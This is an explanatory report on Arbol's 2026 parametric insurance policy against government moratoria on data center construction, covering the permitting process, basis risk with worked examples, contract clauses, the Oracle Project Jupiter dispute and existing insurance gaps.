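# Arbol's insurance against data center moratoria

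## How data centers get permission to build, and how insurance pays

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computer servers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Artificial intelligence has made new ones very large. A big campus needs 200 megawatts to more than a gigawatt around the clock, according to *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, a guide from AGC, the American contractors' trade association. Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026), in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a report for the U.S. Congress, cite a Department of Energy estimate that data centers used 4.7% of the country's electricity in 2024 and will use 9.5% to 15.3% by 2030.

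Opposition to data centers has grown as the industry has expanded. By 7 October 2026, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). A moratorium is a temporary government halt on permits, applications or construction for a type of project. On 20 October, the New York firm Arbol launched an insurance policy that pays developers and financiers a fixed sum when such a halt outlasts an agreed period. The payment's value to a project depends on how far the project has progressed when the halt begins and how closely the fixed sum matches the actual loss.

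### From land option to opening

Most independent developers build data centers for someone else to use. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Data Center Development Series*, the developer usually sets up a separate company for the project, buys the land through it, borrows to build, and leases the finished site for many years to one or more hyperscalers, the largest cloud and AI companies.

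A data center project starts when a developer finds a promising parcel of land and takes an option on it, which is a right to buy it later on agreed terms. Some brokers option a parcel first and then offer it around the industry, as Wicks describes in *Data center development*. An option needs no approval from a public body, but it already puts money at risk. The company that sued Hill County, Texas, over its 2026 moratorium complained that its rights to purchase land had lost value, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026).

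Zoning comes next. If the local code already allows data centers on the site, the developer may be able to build "by right", without the approval of elected officials or the public. If not, the developer has to ask the city council or county board for a rezoning, which usually requires public hearings and a vote. Some places require a conditional use permit instead, or as well. AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permitting for Data Centers* explains that a zoning board grants this permit subject to conditions and can revoke it if the owner breaks them. The permit is discretionary, meaning officials may refuse it or attach conditions even when the application is complete.

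Elected boards sometimes reject projects. On 26 August 2026 the supervisors of Pinal County, Arizona, voted 4–1 against rezoning land for a project called La Osa. The county's planning commission had recommended approval, and the developer had offered to shrink the project by 80%, according to the law firm Holland & Hart's *The Land Use Lesson at La Osa Energy Center*.

Planning officials also review the site plan for traffic, drainage, landscaping and noise. These steps aren't especially slow when they go well. For Cheyenne, Wyoming, Data Center Knowledge gives three months for a zoning change, three to five months for dividing the land into plots, and ten days to six weeks for the site plan. Land outside the city limits may first need annexation, which can take another five months.

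State agencies issue most environmental permits, often under authority delegated by federal laws such as the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. Backup generators and on-site power plants need air permits, and a project that fills wetlands may need a permit from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers. New York's statewide moratorium of July 2026 suspends discretionary environmental permits for the largest sites.

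Connecting to the grid is usually the longest step. Most data centers buy power from the local utility, often a private company with a regional monopoly under state regulation. Its engineers study whether the new demand could overload the system on the hottest afternoons and coldest nights of the year. If it could, the customer must wait for new lines or power plants, according to Lawson and colleagues. AGC puts utility coordination and construction at 24 to more than 60 months, so developers start early and do the zoning work at the same time. State regulators and grid operators can delay a project at this stage, as happened in Texas in August 2026, when the governor ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection. A halt can also apply to a single utility's network, such as the moratorium on new data center connections to AEP Ohio's grid, which lasted until July 2025.

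Foley & Lardner warn that lenders want power and water commitments they can rely on, and that a utility's letter of intent is typically not enough. A project can therefore spend heavily for years before its construction loan closes.

Once it closes, the local building department handles building permits, fire safety approvals and, finally, the certificate of occupancy that lets the owner open. A government can still intervene at this stage. When DeKalb County, Georgia, paused data centers in June 2025, its resolution covered rezonings, building permits and certificates of occupancy, but exempted data centers already operating lawfully.

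### Objections, pauses and vested rights

Saline Township, Michigan, has 2,400 people, corn and soybean fields, and a $16 billion data center under construction. In *Americans Are Angry About Data Centers and Politicians Are Feeling the Pressure* (Coster and Volcovici, 2026), residents said they feared for the water supply, the power grid and the farmland. Nationally, only 14% of respondents in a June Reuters/Ipsos poll said they would support a data center in their own community. The most common worry is higher energy or water prices, which 58.8% of the 1,000 people polled for Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) said would be on their minds. In the same poll, 27.1% mentioned jobs and 26.7% tax revenue.

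States with the largest growth in data center demand generally saw electricity prices fall from 2019 to 2025, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory analysis summarized by Lawson and colleagues, possibly because utilities could spread their costs over more sales. The largest cause of price increases was utilities' spending on their grids, mostly to replace aging equipment and withstand disasters. But residents are worried about the next decade, and one modeling study finds that data centers and cryptocurrency mining could raise average U.S. electricity costs by 6% to 29%. Data centers already appear to be one cause of higher prices in the grid region that includes northern Virginia.

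Data centers' water use is more a local problem than a national one. The Congressional Research Service estimates in *Data Centers and Water* (2026) that data centers directly account for about 2% of U.S. water consumption. But a single 100-megawatt site may consume as much per day as 2,600 households, and municipal systems supply nearly all of the industry's water. Noise from cooling equipment and generators is harder to quantify nationally. JLARC, the Virginia legislature's auditor, has suggested that the state expressly authorize localities to require sound studies before approving a project and to limit its noise afterwards.

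Many local codes contain no standards for any of this, and a moratorium gives officials time to write them. The law firm Perkins Coie (2026) describes "study periods" of 45 days to one year, during which planning commissions draft rules on distance from property lines, generator noise, substations, construction traffic and who pays for grid upgrades. State law commonly requires a stated public purpose and a fixed end date, and often caps the pause at a year, according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*. Ypsilanti, Michigan, chose 60 days, DeKalb County chose 100 days, and Eagan, Minnesota, chose a year, while Harvey County, Kansas, voted in January 2026 for a moratorium that runs to the end of 2028.

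*Pausing Progress?*, from the engineering firms' trade association that publishes *Engineering Inc.*, accepts that governments need time to investigate but warns that pauses can last too long, drive developers to abandon projects, or become a way to avoid deciding. A project may not recover even when the pause ends. *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, from the law firm WilmerHale, advises developers that the rules officials adopt during a pause may matter more than the pause itself, since those rules will govern the project afterwards.

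Governments can stop a data center without a moratorium. A refusal, like Pinal County's, decides one application and leaves the next developer free to try. A permanent ban has no end date. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, an advocacy guide that favors such limits, records that Groton, Connecticut, imposed a one-year moratorium on data centers above 5,000 square feet and then banned those above 12,500. A court order typically follows a lawsuit over a zoning approval or an environmental review, and it settles that dispute instead of suspending a whole class of projects. An insurer has to treat these as separate events, though they may all feel the same to a developer whose project has stopped.

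A moratorium also doesn't necessarily stop every project in its territory. Developers can gain vested rights, the legal right to continue under the old rules, by obtaining certain permits or spending money in reliance on them. In some states a complete permit application is enough, but the majority rule, according to the law-book chapter *Chapter 20 Vested Rights*, requires at least a building permit plus substantial construction or other action in reliance on it. Vorys' *As Governments Move to Pause Data Center Development* notes that data center developers commit large sums to land, engineering and utility work well before building starts. A developer could therefore spend tens of millions of dollars and still have no vested right to build.

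### Indemnity and parametric insurance

Most business insurance is indemnity insurance. The buyer pays a premium, and if it suffers and documents a loss, the insurer repays the measured loss up to a limit, the most the policy will pay. Parametric insurance pays a sum agreed in advance, without measuring the loss, when a defined event called the trigger occurs.

Suppose a contractor loses $20,000 for every day that rain keeps the crew off a building site. The contractor could buy an indemnity policy with a limit of $150,000. (Real policies usually also make the buyer bear the first part of a loss, but this example leaves that out.) Alternatively, the contractor could buy a parametric policy that pays $100,000 once the weather station at the nearby airport has recorded at least 10 millimeters of rain a day for more than five days in a row. The trigger is the rain at the airport. The five days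 are the waiting period, the time the event must last before the policy pays, so the policy pays on the sixth wet day. The premium for either policy is $8,000, which the contractor pays whether or not it rains.

| What happens | Contractor's loss | Indemnity policy pays | Parametric policy pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight wet days, eight days of work lost | $160,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Four wet days, four days of work lost | $80,000 | $80,000 | nothing |
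| Six wet days, but the site drains well and the crew loses one | $20,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Eight wet days at the site, dry at the airport | $160,000 | $150,000 | nothing |

The mismatch between the last column and the loss is basis risk. It can favor the buyer, as in the third row, or leave the buyer with a loss and no payment, as in the second and fourth. The Congressional Research Service reports that the latter happened to the New Orleans school district in 2024. Its parametric wind insurance had a trigger of 100 miles per hour, and it paid nothing when Hurricane Francine damaged the district's schools with slower winds. Indemnity insurance also has gaps, as Insurance Journal (2025) argues. In the first row, for example, the loss exceeded the limit. But a buyer can find an indemnity policy's limits and exclusions by reading it. Basis risk depends on how well the trigger tracks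 the buyer's own losses, and judging that takes knowledge of the buyer's business.

*Uncertain waters* (Garcia Ocampo and Lopez Moreira 2024), a study from two international financial bodies, also lists policies that, instead of a fixed sum, pay an amount that rises in proportion to the event or goes up in steps. Our contractor might prefer $20,000 for each wet day after the fifth. Eight wet days would then bring $60,000, less than the fixed policy pays, but a month of rain would bring far more.

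The attraction is that an insurer can pay in weeks because it has no loss to assess, while an indemnity claim can take months or years. The policy differs from a bet because the policyholder must stand to lose something if the event happens. The insurance lawyer Sullivan notes that the United States requires proof of some actual loss, though its size does not matter and regulators have accepted evidence as slight as text messages.

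Sullivan adds that a good trigger is easy to define and one that a reputable public body can verify. Wind speed and rainfall qualify, and government announcements can too. The reinsurer Swiss Re has sold Hong Kong businesses a policy that pays when a typhoon warning reaches signal 8, regardless of what the storm does next. After COVID-19, insurers sold pandemic policies that paid when an agency declared a health crisis.

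A moratorium is also a public act with a date on it, so the same method can work. Under an imaginary policy with a 90-day waiting period, Ypsilanti's 60-day pause would bring no payment unless the city extended it, however much it cost a developer, while DeKalb County's 100 days would be just long enough. Scope is harder to define than duration, because a moratorium is a legal text rather than a single number like a typhoon signal. It may stop new applications but not construction, exempt projects already under review, or apply only above a certain size, so a parametric policy needs to specify in advance which of these count.

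## What Arbol's policy covers and how it pays

Most of the public information about the terms of Arbol's policy comes from Claims Journal's *Insurer Rolls Out Policy to Protect Data Centers Against Growing Backlash* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story from 20 October 2026, the day the policy launched. Only an act of government can trigger the policy, so a protest or a hostile public meeting brings no payment unless officials respond with a moratorium.

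### The published terms

Developers and financiers can buy the policy. If a moratorium halts a project, the developer has to pay for an idle site, while the lender worries that a company without a finished building won't repay its loan. Arbol began approaching customers through brokers in September, a month before the launch.

A covered action, a government act that counts as a trigger, is a moratorium that halts or suspends data center construction. Evans (2026) describes it the same way in *Arbol launches parametric insurance for gov-imposed data center construction moratoriums*. Local votes evidently count, because Arbol's chief executive, Siddhartha Jha, presented the policy as an answer to decisions by suburban county boards, which political risk insurance usually doesn't address.

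The word "construction" is harder to apply. A developer that still needs a rezoning can't build while a moratorium freezes applications, but it has no construction under way to halt. Arbol's premiums depend partly on the category of permit, which suggests that a freeze on permits can count for at least some buyers, though only the policy wording could confirm this.

The published terms don't cover a council's rejection of a single project, so the policy can address only some of the industry's trouble. Data Center Watch, a monitor from the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, counted at least 106 projects, worth about $198 billion, that stalled or failed amid local opposition in the first half of 2026. That count includes every kind of opposition, so it doesn't show how many of the developers would have had a claim.

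The policy pays only if a covered action stays in effect past a waiting period. Arbol and the buyer agree beforehand on the length of the wait and the size of the payment, and Arbol tailors the terms to each project. Nothing in the public description indicates that the payment grows if the halt lasts longer.

Arbol offers the policy nationwide except in places with active moratoria, where it says coverage would cost too much. Once a moratorium has begun, the main uncertainty is whether it will outlast the waiting period. If a county has just adopted a one-year moratorium and the waiting period is 90 days, the insurer will almost certainly have to pay, so it would need to charge a premium close to the payout.

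Statewide moratoria could make this exclusion much larger. Some 40% of planned US data center capacity is in states that want to pause construction (Stock and Thornton, 2026). On the published terms, a developer in one of those states could still buy cover until a moratorium took effect, but not afterward. It isn't clear whether a project qualifies if its state has a moratorium that doesn't apply to it, such as a smaller project in New York, where the moratorium affects only the largest sites.

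### What Arbol has not published

The public description is an outline, and several of the missing terms could decide whether a buyer gets paid.

| Missing term | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Exact wording of the trigger | Whether a freeze on applications, a governor's order, a utility's halt on connections or a permanent ban counts |
| Rules for counting days | Whether a 60-day pause that officials renew for another 60 counts as 120 days, and whether a court order against the moratorium stops the count |
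| Who decides that the trigger has occurred | How the buyer and the insurer settle a dispute about what a moratorium means |
| Minimum and maximum payments | How much of a large project's loss a buyer can insure |
| Actual premiums | Whether the cover is worth its price |
| Length of the policy | Whether cover lasts through zoning and construction, which can take years |
| Proof of loss | What a buyer must show before it receives the money |
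| Source of capital | Which company pays, and whether it can afford to |

A competitor's product gives some sense of possible payout limits. Descartes Underwriting's *Descartes Launches Parametric Insurance Protection of Up to $140M for Data Centers* (2026) describes cover for lenders, investors and operators against up to 20 perils, including tornadoes, floods and hurricanes. The product doesn't cover moratoria. Its maximum of $140 million is less than 1% of the cost of the $16 billion data center in Saline Township, Michigan. Insurance of this size could pay for a delay at such a project, but it couldn't replace the investment if the project were canceled.

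Choosing who decides whether the insured event has occurred is harder for a moratorium than for the weather. For its weather products, Arbol relies on independent sources such as the National Weather Service, according to its *Parametric 101*. Peru's insurance regulator has proposed making such verifiable data a general requirement. Its draft rule would make payment depend on verifying an event by measuring an objective parameter against a threshold in the policy, according to DLA Piper's *Peruvian insurance authority proposes a regulation on parametric insurance* (2026).

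A moratorium's length fits that model, but its scope may not. If the insurer and the policyholder read an ordinance differently, the insurer could ask an independent law firm to decide, or accept a written notice from the county as proof. Arbol's public description doesn't include a procedure for settling such disagreements.

### A worked example

This example is invented, and none of its figures come from Arbol. A developer is building a data center in a county with no moratorium. The developer buys a policy that pays $20 million if a moratorium stops the project for more than 90 days.

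In the example, each day of delay costs the developer $150,000. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) advises project participants to consider the costs of idle labor, storing and preserving equipment, and extending insurance and the bonds that guarantee a contractor will finish the job or pay its suppliers. The developer would also pay more interest on the construction loan. The example leaves out the premium and keeps the daily cost constant.

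| Length of halt | Cost of the delay | Policy pays | Result for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | $9 million | nothing | $9 million short |
| 120 days | $18 million | $20 million | $2 million ahead |
| 400 days | $60 million | $20 million | $40 million short |

The 60-day halt is an example of the basis risk that buyers fear most, a real loss with no payment. *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* (You) describes the same problem with a $150 million catastrophe bond meant to give Jamaica money after a hurricane. The bond paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl in 2024, despite significant damage, because the storm's air pressure did not meet the bond's threshold. It paid in full after Hurricane Melissa in 2025. If the county ended its moratorium on day 89, our developer would likewise lose $13.35 million and have no claim.

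Two days later, on day 91, the developer has lost $13.65 million and receives $20 million. The payment exceeds the loss through day 133, and the developer bears the cost of every day after that. A fixed sum works best for a buyer who can estimate how long a moratorium will last, which is difficult when officials can extend it.

The policy could instead pay $150,000 for each day after the 90th. It would then pay only $4.5 million for the 120-day halt but $46.5 million for the 400-day halt. The developer would always bear its losses from the first 90 days and would never receive more than it had lost. But the insurer would no longer know the most it might have to pay, unless it also set a maximum.

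Arbol also sells hurricane cover to insurers, and says it reduces basis risk there by basing payments on the client's own data and on past and modeled losses. A data center developer has no long record of moratoria to draw on, so it would have to choose a waiting period and a payment that roughly match its construction budget and schedule.

Actual delay costs also don't rise evenly. A pause may cost far more with several hundred workers on site than while the developer is still drawing up plans. A long halt can bring a sudden loss, for instance if the future tenant gives up and leases space elsewhere. In that case the 400-day row would understate the loss, perhaps by a lot, but the payment would still be $20 million.

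### Can a buyer be paid more than it lost?

After the 120-day halt, the developer receives $2 million more than the delay cost it. Parametric insurance apparently allows this, within limits set by the rule of insurable interest, while indemnity insurance would not.

To buy insurance, a policyholder must stand to lose something, a legal requirement called insurable interest. A speculator who expects a county to adopt a moratorium but has no money in any project there can't insure against the vote. The developer in the example does have an insurable interest. According to Sullivan, U.S. law accepts an actual loss of any size, so a loss of $18 million is enough to support a payment of $20 million.

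The developer may not come out ahead, because it also paid a premium. After a 120-day halt, it breaks even if the premium was $2 million and loses money if the premium was higher.

A moratorium would cost a developer almost nothing if something else was already holding up its project for longer. Connecting to the grid can take years, for example, so the developer might not need a building permit until long after a 120-day moratorium has ended. If it could show no loss at all, the rule that Sullivan describes would prevent payment. But even a small loss, such as one extra month's fee on a land option, might be enough to trigger the full $20 million payment.

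An insurer can prevent this by studying the project's schedule before agreeing on a sum, or by requiring the buyer to sign a statement of its losses after the event. It could also cap the payment at the actual loss, but then someone would have to measure that loss, which would remove much of the speed that makes parametric insurance attractive.

Because Arbol sells to both developers and financiers, a single halt could also lead to two payments. If the developer and its bank each held the invented policy on the same project, a 120-day halt would bring $40 million in payments for $18 million in delay costs. The bank has its own interest in the project, the unpaid loan, but it might lose nothing if the developer kept up its interest payments. Arbol has not said whether it would insure both parties or reduce one payment to account for the other.

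### Arbol and its backers

Siddhartha (Sid) Jha founded Arbol after working as a strategist at the investment firm Citadel. Arbol began offering insurance in 2020 and became known for weather coverage. In 2023 it began selling policies in the United States with the insurer Beazley. These policies cover too much or too little rain or wind, high and low temperatures, and a lack of sunshine, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Beazley Launches Parametric Climate Risk Management Product with new Lloyd's Coverholder, Arbol* (2023). Arbol's customers include farms, builders and energy companies.

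Arbol also sells reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Its reinsurance programs paid out $20 million within a month of Hurricane Milton's landfall in Florida in October 2024, according to Reinsurance News' *Arbol*. That speed is a point in Arbol's favor. A single payment under the invented policy would equal that $20 million total.

Arbol's gross written premiums rose from $2 million in 2020 to roughly $225 million in 2025, and Jha expects them to double in 2026. Gross written premiums are all premiums on policies sold in a period, before any share goes to reinsurers, so they don't show how much Arbol keeps or how large a claim it could pay. Arbol says it has remained profitable.

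Other companies' capital backs much of what Arbol sells. Arbol sold the Beazley policies, for example, as a coverholder, a firm that may issue policies on behalf of a syndicate at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. A syndicate is a group of investors that takes on insurance risk together. When Arbol opened a London agency later in 2023, it again had the backing of a Lloyd's syndicate, one rated A for financial strength, according to Insurance Age's *Parametric climate risk insurer Arbol launches UK MGA*.

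The wildfire insurance that Arbol (2025) announced for homes and businesses in the western United States follows the same pattern. It pays up to $10 million and is backed by the Somers Syndicate at Lloyd's. Insurance Journal reported that Arbol set up an agency in Bermuda in 2021 to provide reinsurance capacity for parametric risks.

Arbol has some money of its own. It raised $60 million in April 2024 in a round led by Giant Ventures and Opera Tech Ventures, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Arbol Raises $60 Million in Series B Funding to Scale Parametric Insurance* (2024). Three payments under the hypothetical policy would use up that sum. The same month, another insurance group announced it would sell Centauri, an insurer with companies in Florida and Louisiana, to an Arbol subsidiary called Lilypad. Arbol was therefore moving into traditional insurance as well as designing policies for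 others to back.

The launch story doesn't identify the insurer or reinsurers behind the moratorium policy. Judging by Arbol's past practice, the policy is probably backed by outside capital. A careful buyer would ask for names, because the payment depends on the company that owes it, and a lender counting on the policy to protect a loan would have even more reason to ask.

### Demand so far

Jha told Bloomberg that companies representing tens of billions of dollars in data center construction had lined up to buy the policy. This may reflect real interest, but it is a seller's claim about its own product. The figure also measures the value of the projects, not the amount of insurance their owners want. Two projects the size of the one in Saline Township would together be worth $32 billion, so a handful of companies could account for the whole figure.

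Companies that have lined up may not have signed. The launch story mentions no buyer by name and no completed sale, and there is no public record of a payment as of early December 2026. The insurance scholar Robert Hartwig expects a slow rollout because Arbol has to fit each policy to its location.

The lack of payments is little evidence of whether the policy works. Even if a developer had bought the hypothetical policy on launch day and its county had adopted a moratorium the next day, the 90-day wait would have lasted until January 2027.

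### Insurance on the resale value of AI chips

The moratorium policy is part of Arbol's wider expansion beyond weather risk. Two weeks before the launch, the company created an Innovation Unit under a new chief scientist (Willard, 2026, *Arbol appoints Atzberger as Chief Scientist to lead new Innovation Unit*). On 19 November it announced another product for the AI industry, which insures the residual value of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI (Willard, 2026, *Arbol launches parametric insurance for GPU residual value risk*). Residual value is what an owner can sell the chips for after some years of use.

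That value matters because some cloud companies use their chips as collateral for loans. Cloud companies, which include CoreWeave and Nscale, buy GPUs in bulk and rent out the computing power. If a borrower stops paying after chip prices have fallen, the lender may be unable to recover the whole loan by selling the chips. *GPU 담보대출에 보험까지⋯AI칩, 금융상품 될까* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, describes talks between the chipmaker Nvidia and insurers about sharing this risk. The talks were at an early stage in late September, and Nvidia had given the insurers information on how quickly its chips lose value. Nvidia wants to reassure investors, and *Nvidia talks to insurers about loans backed by its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) quotes its view that AI infrastructure is "an investable asset class".

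Lenders already use residual value insurance for aircraft, railway vehicles and shipping containers. Friedman writes in *FluidStack and the GPU Financing Problem* that the market for insuring GPUs this way is new and every deal is custom-made.

A parametric policy also needs a reference price that both sides trust. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* finds few well-constructed indices of GPU rental prices apart from the firm's own, and no good reference for residual value, partly because buyers and sellers of computing power keep their deals private.

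Chip insurance could also leave a lender with basis risk. If the reference price followed the newest chips in good condition, it might stay steady while the price of a borrower's older, heavily used chips collapsed. A moratorium could add to the loss, since chips stored while a building waits for permits age without earning rent.

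## What contracts and existing insurance already cover

Developers already pass some of the risk of a moratorium to the other companies on a project, because a contract can specify who pays when a government stops the work. The builder, tenant, lender or landowner then bears the loss. Insurance moves the loss to a company outside the project. Siddhartha Jha, Arbol's chief executive, says that developers previously had no way to transfer the risk, which is much closer to the truth if he means transferring it outside the project.

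### How contracts divide the cost of a halt

A contractor that finishes a developer's building after the agreed date usually owes liquidated damages, a sum for each day of delay set in the contract. *The Unique Schedule Risk of Government Action in Data Center Construction*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Kilpatrick, notes that data center contracts often tie these damages to milestones such as energization, when the site first receives power, and "rack readiness", when the building can take servers. A moratorium could make the contractor miss all of these dates through no fault of its own.

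Other clauses determine whether the contractor then has to pay. A force majeure clause, which excuses nonperformance caused by events beyond a party's control, typically gives a contractor more time but no money. A change-in-law clause applies when a new law affects the work and can give both. A delay clause can also give both if it covers delays caused by outsiders as well as by the developer. A changes clause entitles the contractor to payment for altered work, so it would help if a county's new rules required a different cooling system, but not if the crew only had to wait.

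In an invented example, a 120-day moratorium costs a project $18 million. The developer loses $12 million in interest and delayed rent, and the contractor loses $6 million on idle crews and equipment. The contract sets liquidated damages at $100,000 a day, which over 120 days happens to equal the developer's loss.

| What the contract gives the contractor | Contractor bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|
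| No relief | $18 million | nothing |
| More time but no money | $6 million | $12 million |
| More time and money | nothing | $18 million |

The total cost is the same in every row. A developer with strong bargaining power can push most of it onto its contractor, but a contractor that expects this will probably raise its price, and one that goes bankrupt won't pay.

A contract's wording may also give a contractor less protection than it expected. Some force majeure clauses apply only to unforeseeable events, and Kilpatrick asks whether government action against data centers still qualifies. A contractor that signed in late 2026, after nearly 500 communities had adopted pauses or bans, would struggle to argue that it does. Many clauses also exclude delays in government approvals, and a permit freeze could be described as one. If a moratorium falls under both the force majeure clause and the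 change-in-law clause, the parties will have to argue about which one governs, because the first may give only extra time while the second gives time and money. A developer may also want to stop work until lawmakers vote on a proposed moratorium, and the contract may not cover that wait.

Kilpatrick advises contractors to name moratoria explicitly in each clause and to make the clauses consistent. The firm acknowledges that developers negotiate hard over schedules.

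Early in a project, the developer can leave much of the risk with the landowner. Torys' *Stuck in development* (2026), another law firm's guide, recommends purchase agreements that let the buyer withdraw if the land doesn't get the zoning it needs. It adds that aggressive buyers may seek a right to terminate over a moratorium like New York's. The seller can also agree to receive part of the price only once the site has its approvals and power. An option to buy the land offers similar protection. The company that sued Hill County had spent nearly $1 million on its plans there, including rights to buy more than $80 million of land. These arrangements help least once the developer owns the land and has started to build, when a halt is likely to cost the most.

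By then the developer also has commitments to its tenant and its lender. After the Texas governor ordered an audit of data centers seeking grid connections, Morrison Foerster's *Texas Governor Orders Data Center Moratorium* (2026) listed questions that existing contracts might not settle. These include whether a lender must keep funding a building whose power supply has become uncertain, whether a fixed delivery date still binds the developer, and whether a tenant or lender can act on an expected delay or must wait for a missed deadline.

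These contracts need to treat delays the same way, but often they may not. If the construction contract gives the builder 120 extra days but the lease gives the developer none, the developer owes the tenant for the delay and can't recover that money from anyone. Interest on the loan adds to the loss, since it normally keeps accruing whatever caused the delay.

Large tenants can demand strict terms. Capacity's *Data centre SLA risk drives demand for new insurance products* (2026) reports that speakers at an industry congress in June 2026 described penalties and termination rights in hyperscalers' service agreements that could threaten an operator's ability to repay its debt. Those agreements mainly govern operating data centers, so a construction moratorium would rarely breach one. But a developer negotiating a lease with the same companies can't count on lenient terms on construction delays.

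### Oracle's notice in New Mexico

In September 2026, news broke that Oracle had sent a force majeure notice over Project Jupiter, a data center campus in southern New Mexico. Oracle is the main tenant, and the developer is a unit of the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The campus is part of Stargate, the AI infrastructure program that Oracle, OpenAI and SoftBank announced with President Trump in 2025. Project Jupiter will need 2.45 gigawatts of power, and its developers have put its value at up to $165 billion.

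The difficulty was getting fuel to the site, which needs a natural gas pipeline. In March, the State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. In April, staff at the federal energy regulator protested that the pipeline application was incomplete. Later that month, the developers replaced their planned gas turbines with fuel cells, which also run on gas, and had to apply for a new air permit.

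The permit then stalled too. According to News From The States, the New Mexico Supreme Court in August paused a hearing due to start on 14 September, after an environmental group argued that holding it before the pipeline had its own approvals made no sense. *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (Salas, 2026) reported that the court unanimously lifted the pause on 17 September. News of Oracle's notice came a week later.

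Oracle's force majeure notice cited potential delays in securing power. BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026) reports that, according to a source who spoke to Reuters, the contract made Oracle responsible for securing that power. Oracle was therefore asking to be excused from one of its own obligations on the grounds that the cause was outside its control.

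Oracle wanted to start paying full rent later if the campus missed its planned 2028 opening, not to leave the lease. The same source said that Oracle could not terminate the lease under any circumstances. *Oracle Cites ‘Force Majeure’ on Controversial New Mexico Data Center* (Natarajan, Ford and Seligson, 2026) reported that Oracle could get a three-year delay if both sides agreed that a force majeure event had occurred. Oracle would still have to pay other costs in the meantime, and it would owe rent for the whole lease term once payments began.

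Blue Owl has about $3 billion of its own money in the project. It earns 9% a year during development and expects about 11% after completion. The difference is roughly $60 million a year, or $180 million over three years, and Blue Owl would receive that money later, not lose it. These terms come from unnamed people, and Natarajan and colleagues caution that the maneuver might not free Oracle from its obligations.

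Oracle said force majeure notices like this one were commonplace and did not by themselves establish a delay, and Blue Owl said its financial commitments were unchanged. Oracle's shares still fell by 3% to 4%. An analyst quoted in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) said investors worried that Oracle would have to wait longer for revenue it had already lined up.

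The power problem continued through the fall. The pipeline's expected completion slipped from August 2026 to February 2027, and Oracle considered trucking in gas at about four times the price, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026). A lawyer for Yucca Growth Infrastructure, one of the developers, pressed for an early permit hearing, saying the company would lose $325 million a month from November, Source NM reported. By late October, neither the state Environment Department nor the hearing officer would rule on the timetable, which Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) described as unrealistic. In early November the developers joined the state in asking for a later hearing. This was their first request for a delay, and their finished buildings still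 had no power, according to Gentin's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality permit* (2026).

The $325 million figure came from a lawyer arguing for speed, so it may be high. Even if the true loss were a tenth of that, the $20 million payment in the hypothetical policy described earlier would cover less than three weeks of losses. A policy on Arbol's published terms would probably not pay at all, because no moratorium stopped Project Jupiter. A force majeure clause can be much broader than an insurance trigger, covering problems with pipelines, permits and courts. But Oracle's notice brought no new money into the project and concerned only when Oracle would pay Blue Owl.

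### Builder's risk and delay in start-up cover

Builder's risk insurance is property insurance for a project under construction. It pays when an event such as a fire or storm physically damages the work, materials or equipment on site. A county moratorium causes no physical damage, so the developer has no claim under the policy.

Delay in start-up cover, an addition to a builder's risk policy, pays for the income a project loses by opening late, but only if damage covered by that policy caused the delay. If a fire in the electrical room delays opening by four months, the developer can claim the lost rent, less any initial period the policy leaves uninsured, but it can't claim anything if the county board stops work for the same four months. Bracewell (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders, calls this cover essential for data centers, which may begin earning money as soon as they open,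 but says that buyers often negotiate it as an afterthought.

A moratorium could reduce what an insurer pays after a fire. Standard business interruption wording excludes extra delay caused by laws that regulate construction or repair. If fire damage takes four months to repair and a moratorium delays the repairs by another six, the insurer would probably argue that it owes for only four months.

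Many builder's risk policies also restrict cover if work stops for more than a set number of days, because an empty site is more exposed to theft, fire and water damage. A developer facing a long moratorium may have to persuade its insurer to keep covering the site, and pay a higher premium, while receiving nothing for the delay.

Some property policies include civil authority cover, which typically pays for lost income when a government order blocks access to the insured premises because of damage to other property nearby. For example, a shop would be covered if police cordoned it off after an explosion next door. A data center moratorium wouldn't trigger this cover, because no nearby property has been damaged and the developer can still enter its land.

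Bracewell advises data center owners to check whether their insurance addresses or excludes losses caused by regulation. The advice is mainly about new limits on water, emissions and power use, but it also applies to a moratorium, and a standard policy probably wouldn't cover the resulting losses.

### Political risk insurance

Political risk insurance can pay out even when there is no physical damage. Companies use it mostly to protect investments abroad against governments that seize their property, block them from taking money out of the country or break a contract. Coverage for war and political violence is usually available as well. The sellers include private insurers and public bodies such as the World Bank's Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA).

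The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA) insures cross-border investments into developing countries. The U.S. International Development Finance Corporation also supports projects overseas. A Dallas developer building in Texas would normally be ineligible because its investment isn't abroad.

A Canadian or Japanese investor in the same data center could at least satisfy the foreign-investment condition with a private insurer willing to cover the United States. It would then have to show that the county's action met the policy's definition of expropriation, which generally means depriving the investor of its property or of control over it. MIGA's founding convention excludes non-discriminatory measures of general application that governments normally take to regulate economic activity. A one-year pause on every data center in a county fits that exclusion well, because the investor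 keeps its land and the rule treats its competitors the same way.

Some private policies cover selective treatment, such as officials canceling one foreign company's license while letting its rivals build. But these policies work best for lasting actions against a single company, and most county moratoria are temporary and apply to a whole class of projects.

### What Zurich and Descartes cover

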